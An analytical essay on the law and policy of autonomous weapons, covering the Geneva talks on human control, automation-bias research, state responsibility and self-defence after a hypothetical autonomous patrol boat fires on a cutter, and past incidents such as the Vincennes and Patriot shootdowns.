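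In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo on accelerating the Pentagon's use of AI, directing officials to buy AI on terms that allow any lawful use. CIGI lists the memo among the setbacks for restraint. The directive led to a dispute with Anthropic, which supplied its Claude models to the department on terms that excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop those exclusions, saying that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove vital to national defence but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. Officials replied that they had no plans to use the models that way and that a supplier could not set limits on lawful military operations. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

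The American standard, Directive 3000.09, does not ban fully autonomous weapons, so a licence for any lawful use would have covered them. The private contract in the dispute was stricter than government policy.

### The clauses from Geneva

The Geneva text does not include the word "meaningful". For a long time, the drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". By September 2026, a side event on UNODA's programme had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. In the last week, the chair also changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old phrase encouraged people to read it as ongoing human control over the system. Britain said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that IHL may require. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to attach "human" to both nouns, since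 "control" alone could mean code that keeps a boat within a set area.

The draft also let people exercise control directly or indirectly and listed measures for doing so. Those measures appear close to their final form in delegations' statements and in the chair's explanation of the 3 September draft, recorded in a United Nations transcript.

- States limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of operation. The chair's text had dropped an earlier reference to the number of engagements, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it back. Without it, a boat that keeps to its strait could fire on ten cutters in one night.
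- The system may not change its own mission parameters without a human. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, recorded concern about the December draft's qualifier, "significantly", which leaves room for smaller changes. The chair later settled on "material", because he found "substantially" ambiguous.
- People can deactivate the system. The ICRC noted that the clause concerns only what a user *can* do, so nobody has to be watching for a reason to do it.
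- A responsible human chain of command stands behind the weapon. In Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign accepted this but insisted that such responsibility is only possible if people have meaningful control in the first place.

France remarked that the report omits the subject of mission parameters, so the clause on them may have been cut. Türkiye was still interpreting the clause on the evening of 4 September, a few hours before adoption, so perhaps the group cut it that night. France may also have meant that the report lacks an outright prohibition on weapons that rewrite their own missions.

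State A's boat could satisfy all four measures and still hit the cutter. It stayed in its strait, it followed the rule its commanders had loaded, the operator ashore could have switched it off, and a named officer was in charge. The draft also called for a human determination that the anticipated effects would comply with the law. The boat is weakest on this point, because nobody had anticipated a rescue. But Singapore, citing the ICRC's commentaries, told the group that the law requires reasonable expectation, not perfect prediction.

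Just before adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", according to the United Nations transcript. She said they should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. She added that the clause on mission parameters allows autonomous functions within limits that a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". That description closely fits an armed boat that fires on a vessel closing in on it.

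This is one government's understanding, and the others did not adopt it. Still, the ICRC agrees with its main premise that existing law already requires control, and that this need not be direct control over the machine. The disagreement is over how binding the listed measures are. The ICRC regards them as a minimum for every autonomous weapon. Canada said that it did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Russia would leave the form of control to each state.

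### Is the phrase too vague?

The United States has pressed this objection hardest. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the US argument in May 2025 that human judgment and control was a new term that IHL does not require and states understand differently. The United States wanted the group to spell out existing duties and specific measures instead. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* says the United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas, and Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, found that some states still resisted the concept in March 2026.

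Panama argued in September that human control is neither new nor vague, because states have discussed it in depth for more than ten years. That proves little, since people can discuss a phrase for a decade and still mean different things by it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) argues more convincingly that the content matters more than the term. IHL already depends on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", which lawyers interpret case by case. The American alternative is no more exact, since the US government itself calls "appropriate" flexible.

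The objection does hold for comparisons between countries. Armies have had decades of cases and manuals to work out what "excessive" means. No such record exists for control, so two governments could sincerely endorse "meaningful human control" and still disagree about whether State A's boat complies.

### Control at machine speed

Some delegations wanted people to keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout a system's operation. Singapore's delegate said this would be difficult in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and operators are unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy brief from Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that an operator without at least a few seconds to think can become a rubber stamp. The group wants a minimum decision time, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical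 defensive systems.

The usual answer is for people to exercise control before the weapon fires. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux 2026), a US Army War College monograph, bases the human role on certification, authority, restriction and accountability, most of which a military can settle in advance. This works for a warship's anti-missile gun, because almost nothing else flies at a ship the way a missile does and the crew can decide beforehand what the gun should do.

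A patrol boat has to deal with much more varied traffic, but its owners can also give it more time. At 30 knots a cutter covers 500 metres in about half a minute, and in that time the operator ashore would have to notice the alert, look at the video and decide. If State A had set the warning distance at two kilometres, the operator would have had more than two minutes. The lack of time at sea is therefore partly a choice made in writing the rule, and Singapore's example does not excuse it.

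In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that air defence has already lowered the standard of human control. They examined 28 air defence systems and concluded that decades of automation had turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, who often lack the time, training or understanding of the system to question its output. Governments came to treat this limited role as normal by buying and using the weapons, without ever formally agreeing that it was enough.

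In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado as an incoming missile. The crew fired, killing both airmen. Because the crew made the decision to fire, the engagement would pass any test that only requires a human to approve the shot. It fails Article 36's test because the crew did not have adequate information about why the system had flagged the aircraft.

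Bode and Watts do not show that meaningful control is impossible. Militaries drifted into the present standard without debating it, which is a reason to write down a better one. Their argument is a stronger objection to definitions that take current practice as the benchmark. The ICRC itself defended the Geneva measures by saying that they reflect existing military practice, including with autonomous weapons. Basing the measures on existing practice reassures governments but also carries the weaknesses of that practice into the text.

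### What supervisors do with their time

More time helps only if people use it to disagree with the machine. Psychologists have measured automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated aid even when other evidence contradicts it, in several kinds of experiment.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the other instruments, about two thirds followed it, although the experimenters had told them those instruments were reliable.

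Colin Holbrook and colleagues moved closer to the military case in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw a quick series of images marked as friend or foe. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to identify it as one or the other. A robot or computer agent gave a randomly chosen answer, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire. When the agent disagreed with them, they usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

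Knowing a little about AI may make people rely on it too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

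None of these participants had trained as weapons operators or had a career or a life at stake. Training may reduce the effect, though the Patriot crew had trained and the system still misled them. Task design matters too. In a simulated court case, Ujué Agudo and colleagues found in 2024, people who saw a wrong AI verdict before forming their own view did worse than people who judged first.

In the boat case, this means that a supervisor with two minutes and a screen reading "hostile approach" will probably let the gun fire. The same supervisor might stop it if the system first showed the raw video or played the fishing crew's distress call. A delegate in the Geneva talks made a similar point when he said, according to a United Nations transcript, that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment. The operator needed to know about the rescue before the cutter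 crossed the 500-metre line, and State A could have designed the control room to ensure that.

### What State B can see

Every version of control depends on facts inside State A. Article 36's test depends on what the operator knew, tracing on what a commander understood, the American standard on reviews and training, and the Geneva clauses on a chain of command and a switch. State B can observe only a few outward signs, such as whether the boat ever leaves its box or fires more than one burst. From the cutter's bridge, a boat under excellent control looks the same as one under no control. To prove its control to others, a state would need some way to show them those facts, which none of these standards provides.

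Better control might not reassure State B either. The more firmly State A's officers controlled the boat, the more likely they meant to hit the cutter. Suppose State A announces, truthfully, that its boat was under human control throughout. An officer may have watched the cutter come in and chosen to fire, or a commander may have approved a firing distance months earlier and thought no more about it. Türkiye's reading of the Geneva text would allow State A to make this announcement in either case.

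## When does a machine's attack count as an attack by a state?

State A can be legally responsible for the burst that hit the cutter even if nobody there meant to fire it. Whether State B may use force in reply and whether the two states are now at war are harder questions, because lawyers disagree about how much the answers depend on intention.

### Whose act was it?

The rules on responsibility come mostly from *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts generally accept them as a record of customary law, which binds states because they follow it as law. A state commits a wrongful act when its conduct breaches an obligation it owes. The conduct of any state organ, including a navy, counts as the state's own, even when the organ's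 members exceed their authority or disobey orders, provided they are acting in their official capacity. If State A's government had forbidden the navy to arm the boat, the burst would still be State A's act.

The articles do not mention machines, but they apply to the patrol boat with little difficulty. The boat is equipment, so the relevant conduct is that of the people who loaded the rule and sent the boat to sea with its gun enabled. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has treated mines in much the same way. In a case Nicaragua brought against the United States, the ICJ (1986) counted the American mining of Nicaraguan waters as a breach of the ban on using force, although passing ships set the mines off.

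*Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) reaches a similar result, arguing that the state remains responsible because a commander authorises the weapon's deployment. The article also proposes treating a future weapon that could change its own rules beyond a set framework as if it were an organ of the state. Ordinary attribution would probably be enough because someone would still have decided to deploy the weapon, though the proposal might help if no human decision explained what it did.

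Some states may still contest attribution. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), points out that navies have good reasons to keep secret how much authority they give a machine. After an incident, State A could claim that the boat had exceeded its authority and that the state itself had therefore not used force. Leys leaves open whether this argument is correct, saying only that it would suit the state making it. The argument looks weak, because a sailor who exceeds his orders still acts for the state, and State A should not be better off for having replaced him with software.

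Even if the attack is attributable to State A, the state is responsible only if it has broken a rule. Under the Commission's approach, whether a breach requires intention or carelessness depends on the rule. The UN Charter's ban on using force against another state mentions neither, but some lawyers doubt that a pure accident counts as a "use of force". If they are right, an attack caused by a radar fault might not breach the Charter, though State A would probably still have violated the immunity that government ships have from interference by other states.

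State A's remaining defence is force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it unable to comply with its obligations. The usual example is a storm that drives a military aircraft into foreign airspace. The excuse fails if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. A navy that puts an armed boat under software control in a busy strait knows that radars fail, so State A could hardly rely on force majeure after a malfunction. It would have a better case if a third party had seized the controls despite good security, although State B could reply that anyone who arms an uncrewed boat accepts the risk of hacking. These incidents will also be harder to call unforeseen as they become more common. Even if the plea succeeds, State A may still have to compensate State B for its losses.

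State A could also be responsible for keeping quiet. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible for explosions that damaged British warships because it must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The court did not decide who had laid the mines. If State A's navy notices that someone is feeding its boat false signals, it probably has to warn other ships in the strait. The court also let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the area where the direct evidence lay. State B could ask for the same latitude, since State A holds the boat's logs.

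A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct, make full reparation and, where circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not happen again. Reparation can include money for the damage as well as an acknowledgement or a formal apology. These duties do not depend on proving what State A's officers intended. State B may care most about the assurances, because the same rule will apply to its next cutter.

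Leys draws on a proposal by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof for "war torts", under which a state would pay for serious harm by its autonomous weapons without accepting moral blame. If an autonomous boat fired by mistake, such a payment would give both governments a less humiliating way out of the crisis. But a government that had ordered the attack could also pay and call it an accident.

### Does an armed attack have to be intended?

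Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their "scale and effects", are armed attacks, and that a mere frontier incident is not. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission later ruled that clashes between small infantry units are not armed attacks either, even if soldiers die. The United States rejects this threshold and holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence.

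Under the court's standard, one burst that damages a cutter is probably a frontier incident, whoever ordered it. That would change if the burst sank the cutter with its crew, or if several boats fired on the same evening. In many cases, then, the size of the attack is decisive before anyone needs to ask about intention.

The judges in the same case evidently thought motives could matter, but they did not make intention a requirement. The United States argued that it had been defending Nicaragua's neighbours, partly because of raids from Nicaragua into Honduras and Costa Rica. The court replied that it knew very little about the circumstances of these raids "or their possible motivations", which made it difficult to decide whether they amounted to an armed attack.

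*Oil Platforms* arose from American attacks on Iranian oil installations in 1987 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War. The United States defended them as a response to missile and mine attacks on shipping. In one of those incidents, the *Bridgeton*, a US-flagged tanker, hit a mine. The ICJ (2003) observed that nobody had established that Iran laid the mine "with the specific intention of harming that ship, or other United States vessels". This was one of its reasons for finding that the incidents, even taken together, were not an armed attack on the United States.

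If a state must always show that the attacker specifically intended to harm it, State B has no right of self-defence after a malfunction, however many people die. But the remark can also be read more narrowly. Iran was at war with Iraq and both were laying mines, so the court had to ask whether a mine that hit an American ship was part of an attack on the United States. State A and State B are at peace, and State A's boat was meant to fire at anyone who came too close.

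The court's treatment of the USS *Samuel B. Roberts*, a frigate that struck another mine, favours this narrower reading. The court did not rule out that the mining of a single military vessel could justify self-defence. It ruled against the United States partly because the evidence that Iran had laid that mine was inconclusive. Mine-clearing teams had found mines with Iranian serial numbers nearby, which the judges called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". State A's name on the hull of the patrol boat is stronger evidence, but it would not exclude the possibility that an intruder was steering.

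Lawyers still disagree about whether intention is required. Those who think it is can cite both judgments, and they reasonably worry that accidents would otherwise entitle states to go to war. William Taft, the US State Department's legal adviser when the court decided *Oil Platforms*, rejected any requirement of specific intent. *The Oil Platforms Case* also concludes that the court dealt with the law of self-defence inadequately. Article 51 does not mention intention. Governments failed to settle the matter in 1974, when they negotiated a UN definition of aggression that left the Security Council to consider "other relevant circumstances".

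The closest parallel to the patrol boat comes from the law of cyber operations. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) considers a case in which a state spying on another's computers unexpectedly causes serious damage to the other state's infrastructure. Most of the manual's experts thought intention was irrelevant and only scale and effects mattered. They added that the victim would still have trouble showing that force was a necessary response.

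Leys suggests another reason an autonomous weapon's attack may not qualify. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ held that a state may commit an armed attack by sending armed bands across a border, but not by merely supplying weapons to rebels. If this is a distinction between people and weapons, an attack by an uncrewed boat would not count as an armed attack. Leys also reads the ICJ's mine cases as suggesting that mines do not amount to an armed attack.

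This argument is not convincing, because the court cared about who was doing the fighting. Rebels who receive rifles decide for themselves whether to use them, whereas State A kept its own boat and chose the conditions under which it would fire. The court's remark about a single military vessel also shows that it left the question of mines open. Leys admits that judges might not apply the distinction so rigidly, and suggests an alternative that fits the cases better, which is to treat small attacks by autonomous weapons as frontier incidents. The state would then have to compensate the victim, but the victim would gain no right of self-defence.

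If intention is required, someone still has to decide what counts as intention when people delegate the use of force. In the foreseen-trigger case, State A's commanders expected the boat to fire on State B's cutters, which seems close enough to intending it. The unforeseen-trigger case is harder because the commanders accepted that the boat would shoot at somebody, but not that it would shoot at a rescue vessel. No international court has ruled on whether accepting such a risk is enough.

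### Fighting back after a mistake

Few lawyers would object if the cutter's captain fired at the boat's gun while it was still shooting, whatever caused the burst. Any force State B uses afterwards in self-defence must be proportionate to the attack and necessary to deal with it. The ICJ calls the necessity test "strict and objective".

Whether force is necessary depends partly on when it is used. The United States claimed to be helping El Salvador against rebels whom Nicaragua had armed, but it acted months after El Salvador had beaten back their main offensive, so the court found its actions unnecessary. In *Oil Platforms*, the judges also noted that the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines but never about the platforms' military activities. This suggested that the United States had not considered it necessary to attack the platforms.

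The mining of the *Samuel B. Roberts* in April 1988 injured ten sailors and killed nobody. Four days later, American forces destroyed two Iranian frigates, other naval vessels and aircraft, and two groups of oil platforms. The ICJ held that neither the whole operation nor the attack on the platforms was a proportionate response to the mining of one warship by an unidentified party. It thought a smaller, earlier American strike, launched after a missile hit a tanker, might have been proportionate if it had been necessary.

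If a radar fault caused the burst and State A has switched the boat off, State B has nothing left to defend against. An attack on State A's naval base would then be a reprisal, which international law forbids. If instead the cutter triggered a rule that twelve other boats also carry, and State A doesn't respond to State B's calls, State B faces a continuing threat even though nobody in State A is planning an attack. State B would have a reasonable argument for disabling any boat that threatens its ships, once it had asked State A to withdraw the boats and given it time to do so. Its argument for bombing the headquarters would be much weaker.

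This makes the dispute over intention less important. Even a lawyer who thinks an accident can be an armed attack must ask whether more attacks are coming, and a government that did not mean to attack can usually stop them. The exception is a government that insists the rule was sound and leaves it running.

In the ICJ's view, State B has no right of self-defence if the burst was only a frontier incident. Judge Bruno Simma argued in his separate opinion in *Oil Platforms* that a state may answer smaller attacks with limited force if it does so immediately. The International Law Commission's articles allow a wronged state to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the other state comply with its obligations. Countermeasures may not involve force, but State B could, for example, suspend a fisheries agreement.

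State B may also mistakenly conclude that an officer ordered the attack, sink two of State A's warships, and then learn from the logs that the radar had failed. On the strict view, which Leys takes, a state that uses force when there was no armed attack has broken the law, whatever it believed. State B would have to prove the facts on which it relied. On the more lenient view, the state's belief need only have been honest and reasonable given what it knew at the time. The *Tallinn Manual* experts favoured a test of reasonableness, and several governments seemed to accept something like it after an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, has tentatively supported the lenient view for defensive reactions on the spot, where there is no time to deliberate.

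Milanovic's limit makes sense. The captain has seconds to act and only the evidence in front of him. A government that attacks four days later has had time to ask for the logs, and allowing it the same excuse would reward it for not asking. The law on countermeasures is similarly strict, because a state that wrongly judges itself a victim acts at its own risk.

The nature of State B's mistake also matters, because State A's boat did fire a burst. If an armed attack requires no intention, State B was right that it had been attacked, though it may have been wrong to think force was necessary. If an armed attack does require intention, State B's whole case depends on a mistaken belief about what people in State A intended.

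State A might also plead mistake, arguing that its boat misidentified the cutter as an attacker. The law does not bar autonomous weapons in advance from use in self-defence, as Kleczkowska argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*. But a boat has no beliefs that could be honest or reasonable, so a court would have to look at the people responsible for it. The court could ask whether they had tested the boat in traffic like that of the strait, against attempts to deceive its sensors, and against other uncrewed vessels.

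Leys expects autonomous weapons to push courts towards an objective test, because investigators can ask a soldier what she thought but cannot ask a piece of software. He also notes that a loitering munition destroys the evidence for a self-defence claim when it explodes, and proposes that machines transmit their data to a friendly system before firing. In the patrol boat case, the data would help investigators tell whether the radar was faulty or had read the cutter's speed correctly, but would not settle whether a fast approach to 500 metres was threatening enough to justify fire.

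### Are the two states at war?

Common Article 2 of the four 1949 Geneva Conventions applies them to any armed conflict between states. According to the ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024), no minimum level of violence is required, and a single attack by one side can be enough. The ICJ sets a much higher threshold for an armed attack, so a minor skirmish can start an armed conflict and make IHL apply without giving any state a right of self-defence.

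The ICRC makes an exception for errors, such as accidental fire between allies. Force must be a hostile act and not "the result of a mistake or of an individual acting ultra vires" (beyond his or her authority). The ICRC's 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention adds that the exception applies only if the state concerned does not endorse the act. Even then, the state may be responsible for it.

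The exception affects what State A may do with rescued sailors. Suppose its navy rescues four from the damaged cutter. If an armed conflict has begun, they may be prisoners of war, whom State A can hold until the fighting ends. If the burst was a mistake, they are shipwrecked sailors from a country at peace with State A, which should send them home.

*International and Non-International Armed Conflicts*, part of a commentary on the law governing nuclear weapons, rejects the ICRC's exception for three reasons. First, past wars may have begun with a mistake or an unauthorised act. Second, when regular armed forces have clearly carried out an attack, it is unclear whose endorsement would count. Third, it is contradictory to hold a state responsible for an act but ignore that act when deciding whether a conflict exists.

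The objection that the two rules contradict each other is the least persuasive, because they serve different purposes. The rules on state responsibility determine who is liable, while international humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties must treat each other's soldiers, sailors and civilians. The problem with endorsement is more serious. State A may have made no statement in the first hour, so State B can't know whether IHL applies, and the ICRC's wording does not specify how long State A can stay silent before its silence counts as endorsement.

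An autonomous weapon also fits awkwardly into the ICRC's two categories. A radar fault clearly counts as a mistake, but in the case of the unforeseen trigger, the only mistake was in the rule itself. State A would probably qualify for the exception if it admitted this. If it instead defended the rule and insisted that the cutter should have kept its distance, it would be endorsing the burst. That defense could then help to establish that an armed conflict had begun.

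### Judging hostile intent

The cutter's captain will act on State B's rules of engagement, which normally let a commander defend the ship against a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. Under the US military's standing rules, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against American forces or others they protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, which commanders judge from all the facts known at the time. The burst was a hostile act whichever of the five explanations is true. It is harder to judge whether the boat shows hostile intent when it turns towards the cutter, before it fires.

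Commanders judge whether a vessel is hostile by its speed and course, whether its weapons are pointing at them, whether its fire-control radar has locked on, and how it answers warnings. Agreed procedures for encounters at sea help them read some of these signs. The signs are informative because a crew knows how its behaviour will look. A crewed boat that ignores three radio calls and keeps coming at 30 knots is probably hostile or very badly run. An uncrewed boat may do the same because it has lost its link and is following its last instructions, and its gun may be pointing at another ship only because the boat's camera is mounted on the gun.

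An uncrewed craft can also seem more threatening than a crewed one. EPC's *Shooting Down an Enemy Aircraft is Far from Simple Under International Law* compares two Russian incursions into NATO airspace. It argues that Poland had good reason to treat any drone as an act of aggression, because Poland could not know before impact whether the drone was armed. By contrast, the entry of crewed Russian fighters into Estonian airspace was not in itself an armed attack.

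The argument about Poland depends on the fact that Russia was bombarding Ukraine with armed drones at the time. A general presumption that uncrewed craft are hostile would be a mistake, since many only carry cameras. Commanders may be more willing to shoot at a machine because it has no crew to kill, but that does not make it any clearer what the machine was sent to do.

State A's boat had to make the opposite judgement, about a vessel with people on board, using only distance, speed and an unheeded warning. Better software might recognise a capsized hull or a distress call, but whether an approach is threatening also depends on recent diplomacy and on what a reasonable coastguard would be doing there. If State B's vessel were also uncrewed, neither vessel's behaviour would reliably reflect a choice a person was making at the time. Under the US Navy's 2022 legal handbook, warning shots are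 not a use of force, but State B's software might treat one as an attack and respond with live fire.

Leys proposes that swarms of autonomous weapons absorb the first strike unless human life is at risk. Under this rule, the patrol boat would not have fired, because nobody was aboard and the worst outcome was the loss of the boat. The rule would avoid most of the errors considered here. Navies would accept it more readily for a hundred cheap drones than for a single expensive vessel. Smugglers would quickly learn that they could approach safely, but that seems acceptable for a boat on peacetime patrol.

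The table covers cases in which investigators have established the true explanation and one burst damaged the cutter without sinking it. "Clear" means most lawyers would agree, "disputed" means there are rival positions, and "silent" means no rule or ruling addresses the point.

| Explanation | Is State A responsible? | Did State A commit an armed attack? | May State B use force after the burst? | Has an armed conflict begun? | Was it a hostile act? |
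|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered attack | Clear: yes | Disputed: perhaps too small | Disputed: only if more attacks are likely | Clear: yes, unless the officer lacked authority | Clear: yes |
| Foreseen trigger | Clear: yes | Disputed: perhaps too small, and the intention lies in the rule | Disputed: perhaps against boats that still threaten its ships | Silent on delegated force; probably yes | Clear: yes |
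| Unforeseen trigger | Clear that the act is State A's; disputed whether a reasonable mistake excuses it | Disputed: too small, and perhaps unintended | Disputed: as for a foreseen trigger, if State A keeps the rule | Silent on whether this is a "mistake" | Clear: yes |
| Malfunction | Clear that the act is State A's; disputed whether an accident breaches the Charter | Disputed: too small, and unintended | Clear: no, once State A has switched the boat off | Disputed: no for the ICRC, yes for its critics | Clear: yes |
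| Interference | Disputed: depends on State A's security and on who controlled the boat | Clear: no, if an intruder fired; silent, if an intruder deceived the sensors | Clear: no attack on State A's forces in general; disputed for a boat that still threatens | Silent between A and B | Clear: yes, but perhaps not State A's |

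## How have governments read attacks that may have been mistakes?

There is no publicly confirmed case of an autonomous weapon attacking another country's forces in peacetime without an order. The closest evidence comes from shootings that one side called a mistake and from drones and missiles that may have strayed. The victims faced the same problem as State B after the burst.

### Two shootings in the Gulf

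On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the USS *Stark*, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, and killed 37 sailors. The crew had watched the jet on radar and twice radioed the pilot to ask him to identify himself. Iraqi aircraft often flew that way to attack tankers trading with Iran, and nobody expected one to attack an American ship. The frigate's automatic close-in gun, which might have stopped the missiles, was on standby.

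After an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, Saddam Hussein quickly wrote to President Reagan to express regret. Iraq said its pilot had mistaken the ship for an enemy target inside the war zone. The United States accepted the claim of error, although American navigation records put the ship outside that zone and Iraq never let American investigators question the pilot. Reagan laid much of the blame on Iran, and in 1989 Iraq agreed to pay $27.3 million to the families of the dead.

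On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was in a gunfight with small Iranian boats, and its crew believed a fighter was diving at them. President Reagan expressed regret but called the shooting a proper defensive action, while Iran called it deliberate.

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radars, computers and missiles. Aegis can fire by itself in some modes, but the captain authorised this shot. The navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The mistakes arose as this information passed to the captain. One operator attached a military code to the aircraft, possibly from a fighter on the ground at the airport the airliner had left. Others reported that it was descending,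 and the large displays in front of the captain did not show whether it was climbing or descending.

Aegis also made the American explanation harder to believe. Iranian officials argued that such an advanced ship could not confuse an Airbus with a much smaller fighter. State A would face the same doubt if it blamed a radar fault after spending years advertising its patrol boat's sensors.

The United States had more reason to accept Iraq's claim of error than Iran had to accept the American one. The United States was helping Iraq against Iran, and Iraq had nothing to gain from hitting an American frigate. Iran had good reason to suspect a deliberate attack, because it had been exchanging fire with the *Vincennes* that morning and American forces had destroyed Iranian warships less than three months earlier, after the mining of the *Samuel B. Roberts*.

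The United States also handled its admission badly. It acknowledged the shooting within hours but wrongly claimed at first that the airliner was outside the commercial corridor and descending. The navy corrected both errors in August. William Crowe, who had been the senior American officer at the time, did not publicly concede until 1992 that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters. The captain later received a medal for his service in command. In 1996, when Iran had held its view for eight years, the United States settled Iran's case at the ICJ for $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the victims' families, without accepting legal responsibility.

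Iran did not respond with a larger attack. Some historians think its leaders took the accidental shooting as a sign that the United States was about to enter the war on Iraq's side, and that this helped persuade them to accept a ceasefire two weeks later.

### The Patriots of 2003

When a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Iraq in March 2003, Britain did not suspect that the United States had meant to destroy it, so the British inquiry could concentrate on the cause. The inquiry blamed the system's broad criteria for recognising anti-radar missiles, the Patriot crew's training and a probable fault in the aircraft's identification signal.

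Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls a person who must approve each shot a natural fail-safe, and warns that a fault may recur in every weapon of the same type. The Tornado's loss counts against the first point, since the crew approved the shot. Events over the next ten days supported the second. On 2 April another Patriot unit's computers showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to later accounts, officers ordered the launchers made ready without realising that the system was in automatic mode, and the system fired at once. It killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. Of the cases here, this comes closest to a machine-initiated attack.

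Between those two losses, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. He had seconds to react and did not know whose radar it was, so the alliance made no difference to him. Governments can use what they know about their relations with another state, but the cutter's captain may have as little time and information as the pilot did.

### The Global Hawk

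On 20 June 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large uncrewed American surveillance aircraft, near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said it was over international waters, while Iran said it was in Iranian airspace. Both governments published coordinates, and Iran displayed wreckage.

This time Iran said it had acted on purpose, while the United States suggested a mistake. The commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the shootdown a clear message to America. President Trump said he found it hard to believe it was intentional and supposed that an Iranian general had made an error. He added that a crew on board would have made a big difference.

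After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then called them off. He said he had learned that about 150 people would probably die, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The United States instead imposed sanctions and, according to press reports, carried out a cyberattack. A commander in Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that a crewed American aircraft had been flying nearby and that Iran had chosen not to shoot it down. If that is true, Iran chose the uncrewed target because it was a safer way to send a message. Using uncrewed aircraft may therefore make an attack more likely, as well as making the response milder.

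### Drones over Poland, September 2025

During a large Russian attack on Ukraine on the night of 9 September 2025, Russian drones crossed into Poland from about 11.30 p.m. until around 6.30 a.m. Poland first announced 19 violations of its airspace and later 21, and in November a Polish general spoke of 23 drones. Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026), based on the prosecutors' findings, reports more than 30 drones in 27 places, one of them about 300 kilometres from the border with Belarus.

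Most of the drones were Gerberas, cheap models that Russia uses mainly as decoys to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. They follow programmed routes and do not choose targets, so they are not autonomous weapons. They still pose the problem State B faces, because they had no pilot and their instructions were in Russia.

*NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) reports that Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three Russian drones over Poland. Russia denied targeting Poland and implied that its drones could not reach that far, although their wreckage lay in Polish fields. Belarus's chief of staff said that Russian and Ukrainian jamming had sent the drones off course. He also said that his forces had shot some down and exchanged information with Poland and Lithuania.

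The Polish government decided within hours that Russia had deliberately sent drones into Polish airspace. Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski cited an assessment by the Polish and NATO air forces that the drones had not veered off course, according to EBU Spotlight's *Disinformation floods social media as Russian drones invade Polish airspace*. Meanwhile, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, Alexus Grynkewich, said that nobody yet knew whether the act was intentional (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2025).

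Sikorski argued mainly from the number of drones, saying that one or two might stray because of a technical malfunction but 19 could not be an accident. This argument is strong if each drone goes astray independently. For example, if Russia launched 400 that night and each had a one in a hundred chance of straying into Poland, about four would be expected to do so, and 19 or more would do so less than once in a million such nights. But a single jamming transmitter, or one wrong setting copied into a whole batch, can divert dozens of drones together, so the number alone cannot rule out interference or a shared fault.

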